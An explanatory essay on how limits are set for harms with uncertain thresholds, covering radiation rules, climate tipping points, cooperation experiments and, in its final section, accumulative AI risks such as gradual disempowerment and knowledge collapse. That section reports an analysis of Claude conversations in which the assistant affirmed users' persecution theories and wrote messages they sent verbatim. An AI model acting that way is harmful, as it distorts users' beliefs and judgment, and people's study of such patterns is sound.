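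The limit also applies to each person's dose, not to the total dose. If a million people each received 0.1 rem, nobody would exceed the limit, but the model would predict 50 deaths. The international commission advises against predicting deaths this way when individual doses are very small, because the risk is so uncertain. About one in five Americans dies of cancer anyway, so no study could detect an extra 1 in 20,000. Pappas (2026) notes in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that below a few tenths of a rem it is hard to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer.

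Because no dose is entirely safe under this model, US rules also require anyone licensed to use radioactive material to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when doses are already below the limit.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider both the model and ALARA on the grounds that they lacked a sound scientific basis. The commission published its proposal in July 2026. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the proposal kept the linear model as "the most appropriate" basis for protection and left the dose limits for workers and the public unchanged, though it would allow higher doses case by case. The proposal would abolish ALARA, however, because the commission argued that people had come to read the principle as "as low as possible", which sometimes led to high costs without matching gains in safety.

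Under the NRC's proposed rule, employers would still have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those who might receive more than 0.5 rem. Below 5 rem, they would no longer have to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). The rule would also raise the dose limits for radioactive releases, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sees no technical basis for dropping ALARA. Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) gives August 31, 2026, as the deadline for public comments. ASNT, a professional society for materials testing, expects the rule could take effect in early 2027 if the commission adopts it.

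Keeping the model while dropping ALARA is hard to justify in principle. If every dose adds risk, any dose that is cheap enough to avoid is worth avoiding, even below the limit. The proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable price for avoiding dose. (A person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten.) The commission estimates that the new rules would save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year. At that price, the saving is worthwhile only if the rules add less than about 2,000 person-rem a year. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the commission expects its remaining standards and industry practice to keep doses down.

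Suppose that in the running example there is no threshold, and every unit does harm worth 1.5. People should then stop where 4 − 0.02S = 1.5, at a total of 125. That is the same limit as when a threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 and crossing it cost 150, because each unit in that range also carried an expected loss of 1.5. Whether a threshold exists can therefore make little difference to a planner who weighs average gains and losses.

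The absence of a threshold matters much more to someone who wants to stop at the safe end of the range. Stopping at 100 is then no longer safe, since the first 100 units already do harm worth 150. It also matters to a group that relies on fear of disaster to keep its members in line, because no single contribution can trigger a disaster.

### Slower recovery as a warning

A system nearing a threshold may take longer to recover from disturbances, just as a marble pushed from the bottom of a bowl takes longer to roll back if the bowl is shallow. Scientists call this slower recovery critical slowing down, and it suggests that the system is losing resilience.

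Let x be how far a reading, such as the temperature of the sea, is from its usual level. A simple model is

x next year = a × x this year + a new random shock

Here a is the share of a disturbance that remains after a year. As the system approaches the threshold, a rises towards 1, the point at which disturbances no longer fade. In this model, a is also the correlation between one year's reading and the next, and the variance of the readings is

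variance = variance of the shocks / (1 − a²)

| | Far from the threshold (a = 0.5) | Near the threshold (a = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a disturbance left after five years | 3% | 59% |
| Correlation between successive readings | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Variance compared with that of the shocks | 1.3 times | 5.3 times |

Analysts can look for a rise in both correlation and variance without knowing where the threshold is. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues (2011) tested this in a small Michigan lake by gradually adding predatory fish until the food web changed. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete. The researchers monitored a similar, untouched lake, which helped them rule out the weather as the cause.

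Without such a comparison, false alarms are a serious problem. If the random shocks double in size, the variance quadruples, about as much as it does when a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the system is no less stable. The correlation can rise for unrelated reasons, such as longer-lasting shocks or a change in how people take the measurements. The method can also miss a real danger. A single large shock can push a system over a threshold while it still recovers quickly from small ones, and if conditions change fast enough, the signs may not have time to build up.

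Predicting a date is even harder. Suppose *a* has risen from 0.5 to 0.7 in 50 years. At that rate, it will reach 1 in another 75 years. But an estimate of *a* from 50 yearly readings is typically off by about 0.1. If the starting value was actually 0.6, the remaining time is 150 years, and if it was 0.4, the remaining time is 50 years. Even this range assumes that today's value is exact and that the trend will continue in a straight line.

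### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The best-known attempt to predict such a date concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far north the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Rain and meltwater dilute the salt, which makes the water lighter and less likely to sink, so the circulation weakens. It then carries less salt north, which weakens it further. Past some point, this feedback could shut the circulation down.

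Scientists have measured the circulation continuously across the Atlantic only since 2004, so Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen, of the University of Copenhagen, used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a stand-in. In 2023 they reported that the variance and the correlation had risen. They assumed that the circulation was moving steadily towards a threshold of a standard mathematical form, and estimated that it would collapse around 2057, with a 95% confidence interval from 2025 to 2095.

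That interval doesn't account for the possibility that the assumptions behind it are wrong. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) identified three problems. First, past trends may not continue, and the threshold may not have the assumed form. Second, temperatures in one part of the ocean depend on more than the circulation. Third, ships took few measurements in the 19th century, and the methods researchers use to fill the gaps can themselves change the variance and correlation. When the team repeated the calculation with other temperature records and other stand-ins for the circulation, the estimated date of collapse ranged from 2050 to 8065.

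This range shows that the method can't predict when a collapse would happen, even if one is coming, not that the circulation is safe for centuries. Rising variance and correlation are some reason to think that the threshold is nearer than it was, but someone setting a limit can't use them to estimate how far away it is.

Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025) subjected 34 climate models to extreme increases in greenhouse gases or fresh water. The circulation weakened but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean continued to draw deep water to the surface. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) examined simulations that continued past 2100. In all those with high emissions, deep mixing in the northern seas collapsed, and decades later water stopped sinking in the northern Atlantic. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a weak remnant of the circulation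 can survive after the northern part has failed. But Europe's climate depends mainly on the northern part, so the remnant may do little to protect it.

### Coral reefs

Scientists settled on an estimate of the threshold for coral reefs only after the world had probably passed it. Corals get most of their food from algae that live inside them. If the water stays too hot for several weeks, corals bleach, meaning they expel the algae and turn white. They can recover if the water cools in time, but not if severe heatwaves return every few years.

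The 2025 Global Tipping Points Report puts the threshold for warm-water reefs at about 1.2°C of global warming, within a range of 1 to 1.5°C. Warming has reached about 1.4°C, and the report concludes that the reefs are now crossing their tipping point. A bleaching event that began in 2023 affected more than 80% of the world's reefs. The report projects that extensive reefs will disappear unless warming falls back to 1.2°C, and preferably to 1°C, though parts may survive in refuges.

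Only three years earlier, a widely used scientific review had put the central estimate at 1.5°C, within a range of 1 to 2°C. Anyone who relied on that estimate would have thought the reefs still had some margin, when by the newer estimate they had none. The lower end of the range was 1°C both times. A limit set there would have protected most reefs under either estimate, which is one reason to set limits at the low end of the range.

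Corals bleached around the world in 1998, in 2010 and from 2014 to 2017, so the danger was clear without statistical analysis. But people couldn't tell from these events how much more warming the reefs would survive.

A single figure for all reefs also hides large differences between them, as it would for the 100 lakes. Peter Mumby, a reef scientist at the University of Queensland, accepts that reefs are in decline but points to evidence that corals can adapt, and thinks some reefs could remain viable at 2°C. If he is right, limiting warming is still worthwhile even after it passes 1.2°C, because each additional tenth of a degree affects how many reefs survive.

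## How far experiments bear out the failure of cooperation

A real threshold makes restraint worthwhile for a group, but the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments still failed almost every time when they didn't know where the threshold was. People facing uncertain thresholds in other games did much better, and Colombian fishers cooperated about as well as they did with no threshold. The games differ in several ways, most importantly in how much a player gains by breaking the limit.

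### Why a wider range can raise contributions

Some theorists did not expect uncertainty to be harmful in every case. McBride's *Discrete public goods under threshold uncertainty* (2006) examines goods that a group obtains only if enough of its members pay. According to *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011), McBride found that widening the range of possible thresholds around the same average raises contributions if the good is valuable enough and lowers them if it is not.

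In an invented example, each member of a group pays either 1 or nothing, and everyone benefits if enough people pay. The number of payers needed is five on average.

| Number of payers needed | Chance in the narrow range | Chance in the wide range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 60% | 40% |
| 6 | 20% | 20% |
| 7 | – | 10% |

A payment is worth making only if its chance of being decisive, multiplied by the benefit to the payer, is more than 1. If the benefit is 12, the sixth payment in the narrow range has a 20% chance of being decisive and is worth 2.4 to the payer, while a seventh is worth nothing, so six people pay. In the wide range, the seventh payment is worth 1.2, so seven people pay. If the benefit is only 2, the fifth payment in the narrow range is worth 1.2, so five people can still have reason to pay. In the wide range, no payment is worth more than 0.8,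 so nobody pays.

Barrett and Dannenberg's formula implies the same. If each of their players had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, the widest range would have given them reason to contribute 200 chips, compared with 150 for a known threshold.

Laboratory tests broadly support McBride. According to Dannenberg and colleagues, McBride's 2010 experiment found that uncertainty about the threshold reduced cooperation when the good was worth little but could increase it when the good was worth more. Some other researchers found that uncertainty helped cooperation when the average threshold was high and hurt it when the average was low. Others found that a moderate amount of uncertainty could help, while a large amount did not.

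### Starting from a level known to be safe

The players with chips began with an empty pool and had to give up chips for any safety they gained. People who share an aquifer often start out safer, because they inherit a level of pumping that has done no harm. Diekert asks what such users do when they face the same choice every year and nobody can enforce a limit.

In this model, the users go beyond the safe level once or never. If they stay at that level this year, they learn nothing new, so they face the same choice next year and have the same reason to stay. Reaching a higher level in small steps would be no safer than going there at once and would only delay the extra water, so any increase comes in the first year. If the aquifer survives, the users stay at the new level.

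The push is usually too large. A user who pumps more keeps the extra water that year but bears only a share of the added risk. A safe push also shows everyone that they can use more, but the user ignores this benefit to the others and so pushes less. Diekert finds that the first effect is larger in most cases.

In Diekert's worked example, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and the whole yearly supply, and each user's benefit grows with the square root of the water they receive. The table applies the formulas to a supply of 100 units and ten users, who value a benefit next year at 80% of the same benefit now.

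| Yearly use known to be safe | Best total for the group | Total that ten separate users choose | Chance that their choice causes a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 100 | 100% |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50% |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 0% |

Holding is best for the group once the safe level reaches about 38, but ten users acting separately hold only once it reaches about 64. Above that level, each user has so much to lose and so little to gain that self-interest leads to the same result as a perfect agreement. Diekert made the users unusually impatient to magnify the effect of acting separately. If they valued next year 95% as much as this year, instead of 80%, ten users would hold once the safe level reached about 43.

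Barrett found a sharp difference between known and unknown thresholds in a game that people play once. Diekert concludes that this sharp difference disappears when they play repeatedly. But the cautious outcome is never the only stable one. If everyone else is about to drain the aquifer, a user does best by grabbing a share too. Caution is fairly robust in Diekert's example, where a user often does better by being cautious even if they think there is a 50% chance that all the others will grab. Real people may be less reliably cautious. Diekert cites an experiment by Bochet and colleagues (2013) in which players failed to settle on the cautious outcome, though it is unclear whether they could communicate.

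The model also leaves out much of what happens in real aquifers and fisheries. Diekert admits that few resources show a single increase in use followed by either collapse or steady use. Users may increase their use repeatedly if they can expand only gradually, or if larger overshoots of the threshold do more damage. When the resource runs down, fear of the threshold can slow its use but can't produce the best possible path. The result is most convincing for a resource that refills each year and is already valuable at a level people know to be safe.

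### Ten rounds of giving

Researchers have used a ten-round game to see how repetition changes behaviour. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) recruited 180 students in Magdeburg to play in groups of six. Each student received €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 to a common account in each round. If the group's total was below the threshold after ten rounds, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money. After every round, players saw what the others had given, and twice they could propose a target for the group.

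Ten groups knew that the threshold was €120. Another ten knew only that it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from zero to €240. The last ten faced ambiguity because they did not know the odds, which depended on how another student had distributed 52 balls among the same 13 values without knowing what they were for.

| What players knew about the threshold | Average total contributed | Lowest and highest group totals | Groups that gave at least €120 |
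|---|---|---|---|
| It was €120 | €121.20 | €120 and €126 | 10 of 10 |
| Its range and the odds | €101.40 | €58 and €122 | 2 of 10 |
| Its range but not the odds | €83.00 | €26 and €118 | None |

The fall from €121 to €101 is mostly not a failure of cooperation. Each euro players give leaves them with less to protect, and giving €240 would leave them with nothing, so it makes no sense to aim for that total. A group that knew the odds could expect to earn the most by giving €100 in total, even with a 54% chance of disaster. The average group gave almost exactly this amount, while purely selfish players would have given no more than €40.

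Groups gave less on average when the odds were unknown than when they were known, and their totals varied more. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that ambiguity is particularly damaging, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest because their regressions show no statistically significant difference in contributions between the two conditions.

They place more weight on what happened in the first round. Under ambiguity, the group that gave the least in total, €26, had given €6 in the first round, and the group that gave the most, €118, had given €14. First-round giving was strongly correlated with later giving under both kinds of uncertainty. Proposals, which cost nothing, were a weaker guide, and hardly one at all under ambiguity. When asked afterwards about fairness, 40% of the players facing ambiguity said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared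 with 3% when the threshold was known. An early sacrifice may therefore encourage others to give, but generous people tend to give more in every round, so the correlation can't show how much of the later giving the early sacrifice caused.

### A warning halfway through

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Mark Hurlstone, Ben White and Ben Newell used nearly the same game to test early warnings. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia and gave each $40. In three of the four versions, players at first knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. In two of these three, players unexpectedly learned before the sixth round that the range was narrower. Players then made new proposals and pledges.

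| Range in the second half of the game | Average total contributed | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119.00 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 (no warning) | $101.40 | 3 of 10 | 42% |
| $84 to $156 (wide warning) | $109.40 | 4 of 10 | 38% |
| $108 to $132 (narrow warning) | $124.20 | 7 of 10 | 61% |

The narrow warning, which placed the threshold within 10% of $120, clearly raised contributions in the second half, but the wide warning, which placed it within 30%, made no significant difference. The chance of avoiding disaster rose from 42% to 61%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Hurlstone and colleagues think a larger experiment would probably have confirmed it.

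Those odds understate how much the warning changed behaviour, because a narrower range rules out very low thresholds as well as very high ones. A group that gave $101 had a 42% chance of safety when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, but it would have had a 24% chance after the wide warning and none after the narrow one. The players who received the narrow warning gave more, which they had to do to have any chance of safety.

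Eight of the ten groups still stopped short of $132, or $22 per player, which would have removed all risk. In a group that gave $120, each player had $20 left and an even chance of losing most of it, so the expected amount kept was $11. If the group had given $132, each player would have kept $18 for certain.

The incentives explain why. When the total is close to $132, giving one more dollar saves the giver only 68 cents on average, because it lowers the chance of losing about $16 by 1 in 24. It saves the group as a whole about $4. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that self-interested players would stop at about $125 after the narrow warning, almost exactly where the groups stopped.

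Uncertainty did far less damage in this game than in Barrett and Dannenberg's. Hurlstone and colleagues see this as a sign that uncertainty matters less when people interact repeatedly. But the two games also used different ranges of possible thresholds. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, the first 100 chips gave no protection, whereas in this one the range started at zero, so every dollar reduced the risk. This difference must account for some of the apparent benefit of repetition.

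Both warnings left the average threshold at $120. A real warning might reveal that the threshold is closer than people thought, which could prompt them to do more or make them give up. Players also had no reason to expect a warning. If people knew one might come, some might wait for it before acting.

### Talking before taking

In many real cases, people protect a shared resource by taking less from it, not by paying into a fund. Ahsanuzzaman, Palm-Forster and Suter (2022), in *Experimental evidence of common pool resource use in the presence of uncertainty*, studied this situation with 318 students at the University of Delaware. In each round, six players claimed tokens from a shared account. If their claims added up to more than the threshold, everyone got nothing for that round, and the account was restored for the next. The threshold was 100 tokens in one version and equally likely to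 be 50, 100 or 150 in another. In a third version, players weren't told the odds. In some rounds, players could exchange text messages for 90 seconds before making their claims.

| What players knew about the threshold | Groups claiming over 100, without messages | Groups claiming over 100, with messages | Collapses without messages | Collapses with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was 100 | 23% | 5% | 23% | 5% |
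| 50, 100 or 150, with known odds | 73% | 35% | 62% | 45% |
| 50, 100 or 150, with unknown odds | 64% | 30% | 55% | 36% |

Uncertainty made overuse much more common, and talking roughly halved it. Talking reduced the number of collapses less, but some collapses are unavoidable if players aim for the highest average earnings. The best total for the group is 100 tokens, which is too much whenever the threshold is 50, so the resource would collapse in a third of rounds even if the group cooperated perfectly. Groups that could talk came fairly close to that rate.

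Messages helped even though players could break their promises and had a strong reason to. If everyone claims an equal share of 100 tokens, each has a two-thirds chance of getting about 17, or 11 on average. A player who claims 67, gambling that the threshold is 150, gets 22 on average and leaves the others much worse off. Selfish players who don't mind risk would end up claiming 150 in total.

In this experiment, players claimed slightly less when the odds were unknown than when they were known, and the difference in collapses was not significant. Ahsanuzzaman and colleagues note that this contradicts the findings from Magdeburg. A possible explanation in theory is that people who dislike unknown odds assume a low threshold is likely and so take less. But players' attitudes to ambiguity, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict their claims. Together, the two experiments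 give little reason to think that unknown odds are reliably worse for cooperation than known ones.

A third experiment suggests that partial information makes little difference. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management*, had 360 people in 90 groups of four harvest a shared resource in continuous time. Groups that knew only that a threshold existed cooperated about as well as groups that also knew its range. When everyone later learned the exact location, the earlier difference in information had no lasting effect on whether groups avoided crossing it. This fits Barrett and Dannenberg's results and those of the test of warnings, where narrowing the range helped little until it became very narrow.

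### Fishers on the Colombian coast

Nearly all of these players were students or other people on a university campus. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) instead worked with 256 fishers in four communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast. Groups of four shared a stock of 50 imaginary fish, could talk freely, and earned 500 pesos, about 14 US cents, for each fish they caught. The researchers set the show-up fee and the prices so that a day at the workshop paid about as much as a day's work.

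After six ordinary rounds, the researchers restored the stock to 50, and three-quarters of the groups faced the possibility of a climate event, such as a loss of oxygen in the water. Before the event, a remaining stock of 20 to 34 fish grew by ten each round. Afterwards, a stock of 28 to 34 still grew by ten, but a stock of 5 to 27 grew by only one, so the threshold was 28 fish. The event was certain to happen at once in one version, had a 50% chance of happening in each round in another, and had a chance somewhere between 10 and 90% in a third.

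Fishers in all three versions caught less than those who faced no event, and the reduction was largest when the chance was 50%. The researchers measured cooperation by comparing each catch with a fair share of the fish above the best stock level. With 50 fish in the water and a threshold of 28, for example, a fair share was 5.5. By this measure, cooperation did not change significantly in any version. Fishers facing the unknown chance coordinated less closely, but groups that made agreements mostly kept to them and fished less.

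This contradicts earlier theory and experiments much less than Rocha and colleagues suggest, because the fishers knew where the threshold was and were unsure only whether the event that activated it would happen. A group could remove all risk by leaving 28 fish in the water, and anyone could see when it had left fewer. Barrett and Dannenberg had also found that players cooperated well when they knew the location of the threshold but not the size of the loss.

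The uncertainty about the event didn't last long either. With a 50% chance in each round, the event had an 88% chance of happening within three rounds and was almost certain to happen within ten.

Keeping to the limit also required little sacrifice. A stock of 28 grew as fast as a stock of 20, so staying at the higher level meant leaving eight extra fish in the water once, or two per fisher. If one fisher took another fish when 28 remained, and the event had already happened, the stock would grow by one instead of ten, and each fisher's share of the loss would be 2.25 fish. Even if the chance that it had happened was only 50%, each fisher would lose an average of 1.1 fish in the next round alone, more than the single fish gained. Fishers who expected the game to continue therefore had a selfish reason to stop at 28.

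The choice of comparison matters too, because the reduction in fishing is relative to groups that faced no threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg's students likewise contributed more chips with an uncertain threshold than with none.

Schill and Rocha (2023), in *Sustaining local commons in the face of uncertain ecological thresholds*, analyse the same 256 fishers by group, so their results are not an independent test. They find that groups unsure about the threshold were likely to keep more fish in the water. Once groups were past the threshold, unequal catches and differences between communities affected how much they fished, but this uncertainty did not. These factors seemed to weaken or even cancel the effect of uncertainty.

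Both papers recommend focusing less on precise estimates and more on telling people which thresholds may exist and what crossing them would do. That is sensible where nobody can measure the threshold, and the experiment shows that people whose livelihoods depend on a resource may respond to a possible danger. But the experiment can't show that an exact location is unimportant, because every group had one.

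### What a player gains by breaking the limit

Many of these disagreements shrink when the games are compared for a player deciding whether to exceed a safe limit by one unit. The table shows the case where everyone else keeps to the limit. For the fishers, it includes only the next round's loss, calculated with a 50% chance that the event has happened.

| Game and range | Gain from breaking the limit by one unit | Average loss to the same player | What groups did |
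|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 100 to 200 | €0.95 | €0.15 | Gave 39% of the chips needed for full safety |
| Chips, 140 to 160 | €0.95 | €0.75 | Gave 73% |
| Chips, 145 to 155 | €0.95 | €1.50 | Gave 99% |
| Ten rounds, $84 to $156 | $1.00 | $0.18 | Gave 70% of the money needed for full safety |
| Ten rounds, $108 to $132 | $1.00 | $0.68 | Gave 94% |
| Fishing, threshold at 28 | 1 fish | 1.1 fish | Fished less, with no significant change in cooperation |

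Within each game of giving, groups came closer to full safety as the player's own loss from a breach approached the gain. This supports the reasoning behind Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line. However, people on the side of the line where cooperation should fail usually gave more than pure self-interest predicts, except in the groups that received the narrow warning. The fishers were on the side where cooperation should succeed, so their cooperation is not evidence against the line.

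Repetition seems to help as well. When a breach cost the player about a sixth of what it gained, groups gave 39% of what they needed in the single-round game and 70% in the ten-round game. When it cost around three-quarters, they gave 73% and 94%. Players who see one another's contributions can reward early generosity and notice broken promises. But the two games also differ in group size, payoffs and starting information, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of repetition. An experiment could isolate it by giving one-round and ten-round groups the same payoffs and the same range.

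Whether people give or take explains less of the difference in results. Both the students in Delaware and the fishers in Colombia took from a shared resource, but the students often exceeded the best total while the fishers mostly held back. Talking may explain part of this, since students who could talk did much better than those who couldn't, and all the fishers could talk. Fishers may also be more careful with a shared stock than students are, but these experiments can't settle that because the fishers also played a game with better incentives. Hiding the threshold's location from fishers, or having students play the fishers' game, would help show whether the difference came from the players or the game.

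An uncertain threshold is therefore least likely to break cooperation among a few people who talk regularly, already live well at a level they know to be safe, and would each lose more than they gained by exceeding it. A village that shares an aquifer may be in this position. Countries negotiating over the climate mostly aren't, because they have to make costly cuts rather than stay at the present level, and each bears only part of the damage it causes. They also can't be sure that the present level is safe, since a crossed threshold can go unnoticed for decades.

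## Which harms from AI could build up towards a threshold

Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do harm in much the way carbon dioxide does, through many small effects that could together push society past a point of no return. A cap on such a total would need four things:

1. **A control variable.** People need something they can measure, such as a concentration or a catch.
2. **Contributions that add up.** A unit of harm should count the same whoever causes it.
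3. **A reason to expect a threshold.** There should be evidence, or at least a mechanism, for abrupt change beyond some total.
4. **A way to attribute shares.** Someone has to be able to work out who contributed how much.

Carbon dioxide meets all four conditions. Scientists measure its concentration, a tonne has the same effect wherever it comes from, feedbacks can push ice sheets past a tipping point, and governments can estimate emissions from fuel use. Some of the conditions are stricter than others. Radiation limits work without a threshold because regulators base them on acceptable harm. But without a control variable, nobody can tell whether a limit has been exceeded.

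AI's own emissions pass the test for the same reason. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites company figures showing that Google's emissions rose 51% between 2019 and 2024. These emissions already count towards the world's carbon budget, so they need no separate threshold. AI's indirect effects on the environment, such as making a polluting activity cheaper and therefore more common, are much harder to quantify.

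### Wearing down resilience

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes an "accumulative" route to catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate. Most accounts of an AI catastrophe instead involve one sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control.

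Her example is set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public too divided to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

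This is a thought experiment with no control variable, because the thing that runs out is resilience, which has no agreed unit. The harms from the disruptions also can't simply be added together, as tonnes of carbon can, because each disruption can make the others worse. Suppose fake content and cyberattacks would each raise the chance of collapse by 1 percentage point alone, but by 5 points together. The extra 3 points come from the combination, so there is no obvious way to divide them among the people responsible.

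Kasirzadeh expects a threshold because other tightly connected systems have one. In a power grid, for example, one failure can overload neighbouring parts until the whole network goes down. That makes a threshold plausible, but she leaves its value outside the scope of her paper and treats the search for early-warning signals as an open problem. The threshold would also vary with the shock, since a society that could survive a short blackout might not survive a long one.

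She considers the objection that tracking so many small effects may be impossible. She replies that recognizing how these effects interact would help people design better monitoring, and she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. This is a good argument for monitoring, but it doesn't identify what the monitors should measure.

These harms are also hard to attribute. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent and no defining event. It concludes that much of the risk management has to happen downstream, for example by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, add that responsibility for such risks is too diffuse for traditional forms of accountability.

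### Losing influence gradually

Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this dependence will weaken as AI takes over human work, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. If people lose influence in one area, they could also lose it in others. For instance, companies that profit from replacing workers could spend the money on shaping laws and public opinion. They think the result could be "effectively irreversible", since a state with automated security forces would have less to fear from protest.

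The labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, is a possible control variable for this argument. In the US it has been about 60% for more than a century, a long stable record somewhat like the one the Holocene provides for the climate. Statisticians already measure it, and wages can be added up across companies.

But the labour share is a poor measure of influence. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 in wages. If AI then adds 50 to output without creating any jobs, the labour share falls to 40%, although no worker earns less. Kulveit and colleagues would count this as a loss of relative influence, though others might see a country that had become 50% richer. Influence could also decline while the labour share held steady, if people kept their jobs but let AI make the decisions.

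The team suggests other measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the share of popular culture that people create. They admit that for many social systems, nobody has an outside reference point for judging how well the system serves people.

The argument includes a mechanism for a threshold but no estimate of where it lies. Its closest precedent is the "rentier state", which lives on income from oil or similar sources, so it depends less on its citizens' taxes and can become more independent of them. This precedent supports the direction of the argument, but it doesn't show whether a labour share of 50% would be safe or whether 20% would be too low.

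Competition makes harm difficult to attribute. A company's payroll records show how many workers it replaced, but it may have replaced them only because its rivals did. Kulveit and colleagues expect competitors to displace anyone who refuses to do the same.

Individual conversations are easier to count. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's elaborate theories of persecution, and in others it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

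Severe potential for such harm appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. At a rate just below that, 100 million conversations a day would include almost 100,000 cases. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Users also approved of these conversations more often than average, so companies that train AI to please its users may have little incentive to reduce them.

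These counts largely satisfy three conditions, because anyone with access to the data can count the cases, add them up and assign each one to a company's product. However, they measure the potential for harm in single conversations, not society's loss of influence. They leave out someone who loses a job to AI but fully understands the situation, and they may include someone who lets Claude write their love letters but can still vote and go on strike. There is also no particular reason to expect a threshold in the number of such conversations, so a limit on them would have to be based on how much harm is acceptable, as the radiation limits are.

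### The collapse of shared knowledge

The clearest case for a threshold comes from an economic model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). The model starts from the observation that good decisions need general and specific knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs to know how diseases work and what is particular to the patient. Working through a difficult case improves both kinds of knowledge, and the general knowledge eventually helps other doctors too. If AI can diagnose the patient, the doctor has less reason to work through the case, and medicine loses a small contribution to its general knowledge.

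In slightly simplified notation, the stock of general knowledge changes as follows:

1 / K<sub>next</sub> = 1 / (K + N) + D

K is the current stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people understand the world. N is the new knowledge that people together add, and D is how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. Suppose D is 0.1 and K is 5. If people add 5, the stock stays at 5. If AI advice leads them to add only 3, it falls to 4.4. General knowledge makes specific knowledge useful, so a smaller stock makes learning less rewarding, and people then add even less.

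Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4. When little knowledge is left, maintaining half as much takes only a quarter of the effort. With an elasticity of 2, halving the stock of knowledge cuts people's effort only to a half, which is more than enough to maintain what is left, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, and the remaining knowledge is gradually lost.

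Above that line, the model has two thresholds. One is a critical stock of knowledge, below which losses cause further losses until no knowledge is left. The other is a critical level of AI accuracy. More accurate AI raises the critical stock and lowers the stock that people's efforts can sustain. Once AI is accurate enough to make these two stocks equal, knowledge collapses however much there was at the start.

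The level of AI accuracy that is best for society is below the critical level. In very large communities, it approaches ε / (1 + ε) of the critical level, where ε is the elasticity, so an elasticity of 5 gives 83%. The gap exists because more accurate AI erodes knowledge well before the collapse, and at some point that loss outweighs the benefit of better advice. The gap is not a buffer against uncertainty, because the planner in the model knows exactly where the threshold is.

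MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a policy in which governments would first suspend AI systems that give personalized advice, so that people could rebuild the stock of knowledge, and then permanently cap the systems' accuracy. This cap would limit how good the advice is, rather than a total shared by many contributors.

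Outside the model, a control variable is hard to find. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, discuss the best-known evidence, which comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to similar platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats and company documents, and a count of public questions can't distinguish knowledge people stopped producing from knowledge they keep elsewhere.

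Nobody has measured the elasticity of effort for this purpose either, and it probably varies widely. Doctors and lawyers have to train for years and can lose their licences, so they may go on learning even when AI gives good answers. People who learn only to solve an immediate problem may stop. If most of the important knowledge comes from people like doctors and lawyers, AI could reduce the stock of knowledge without causing it to collapse.

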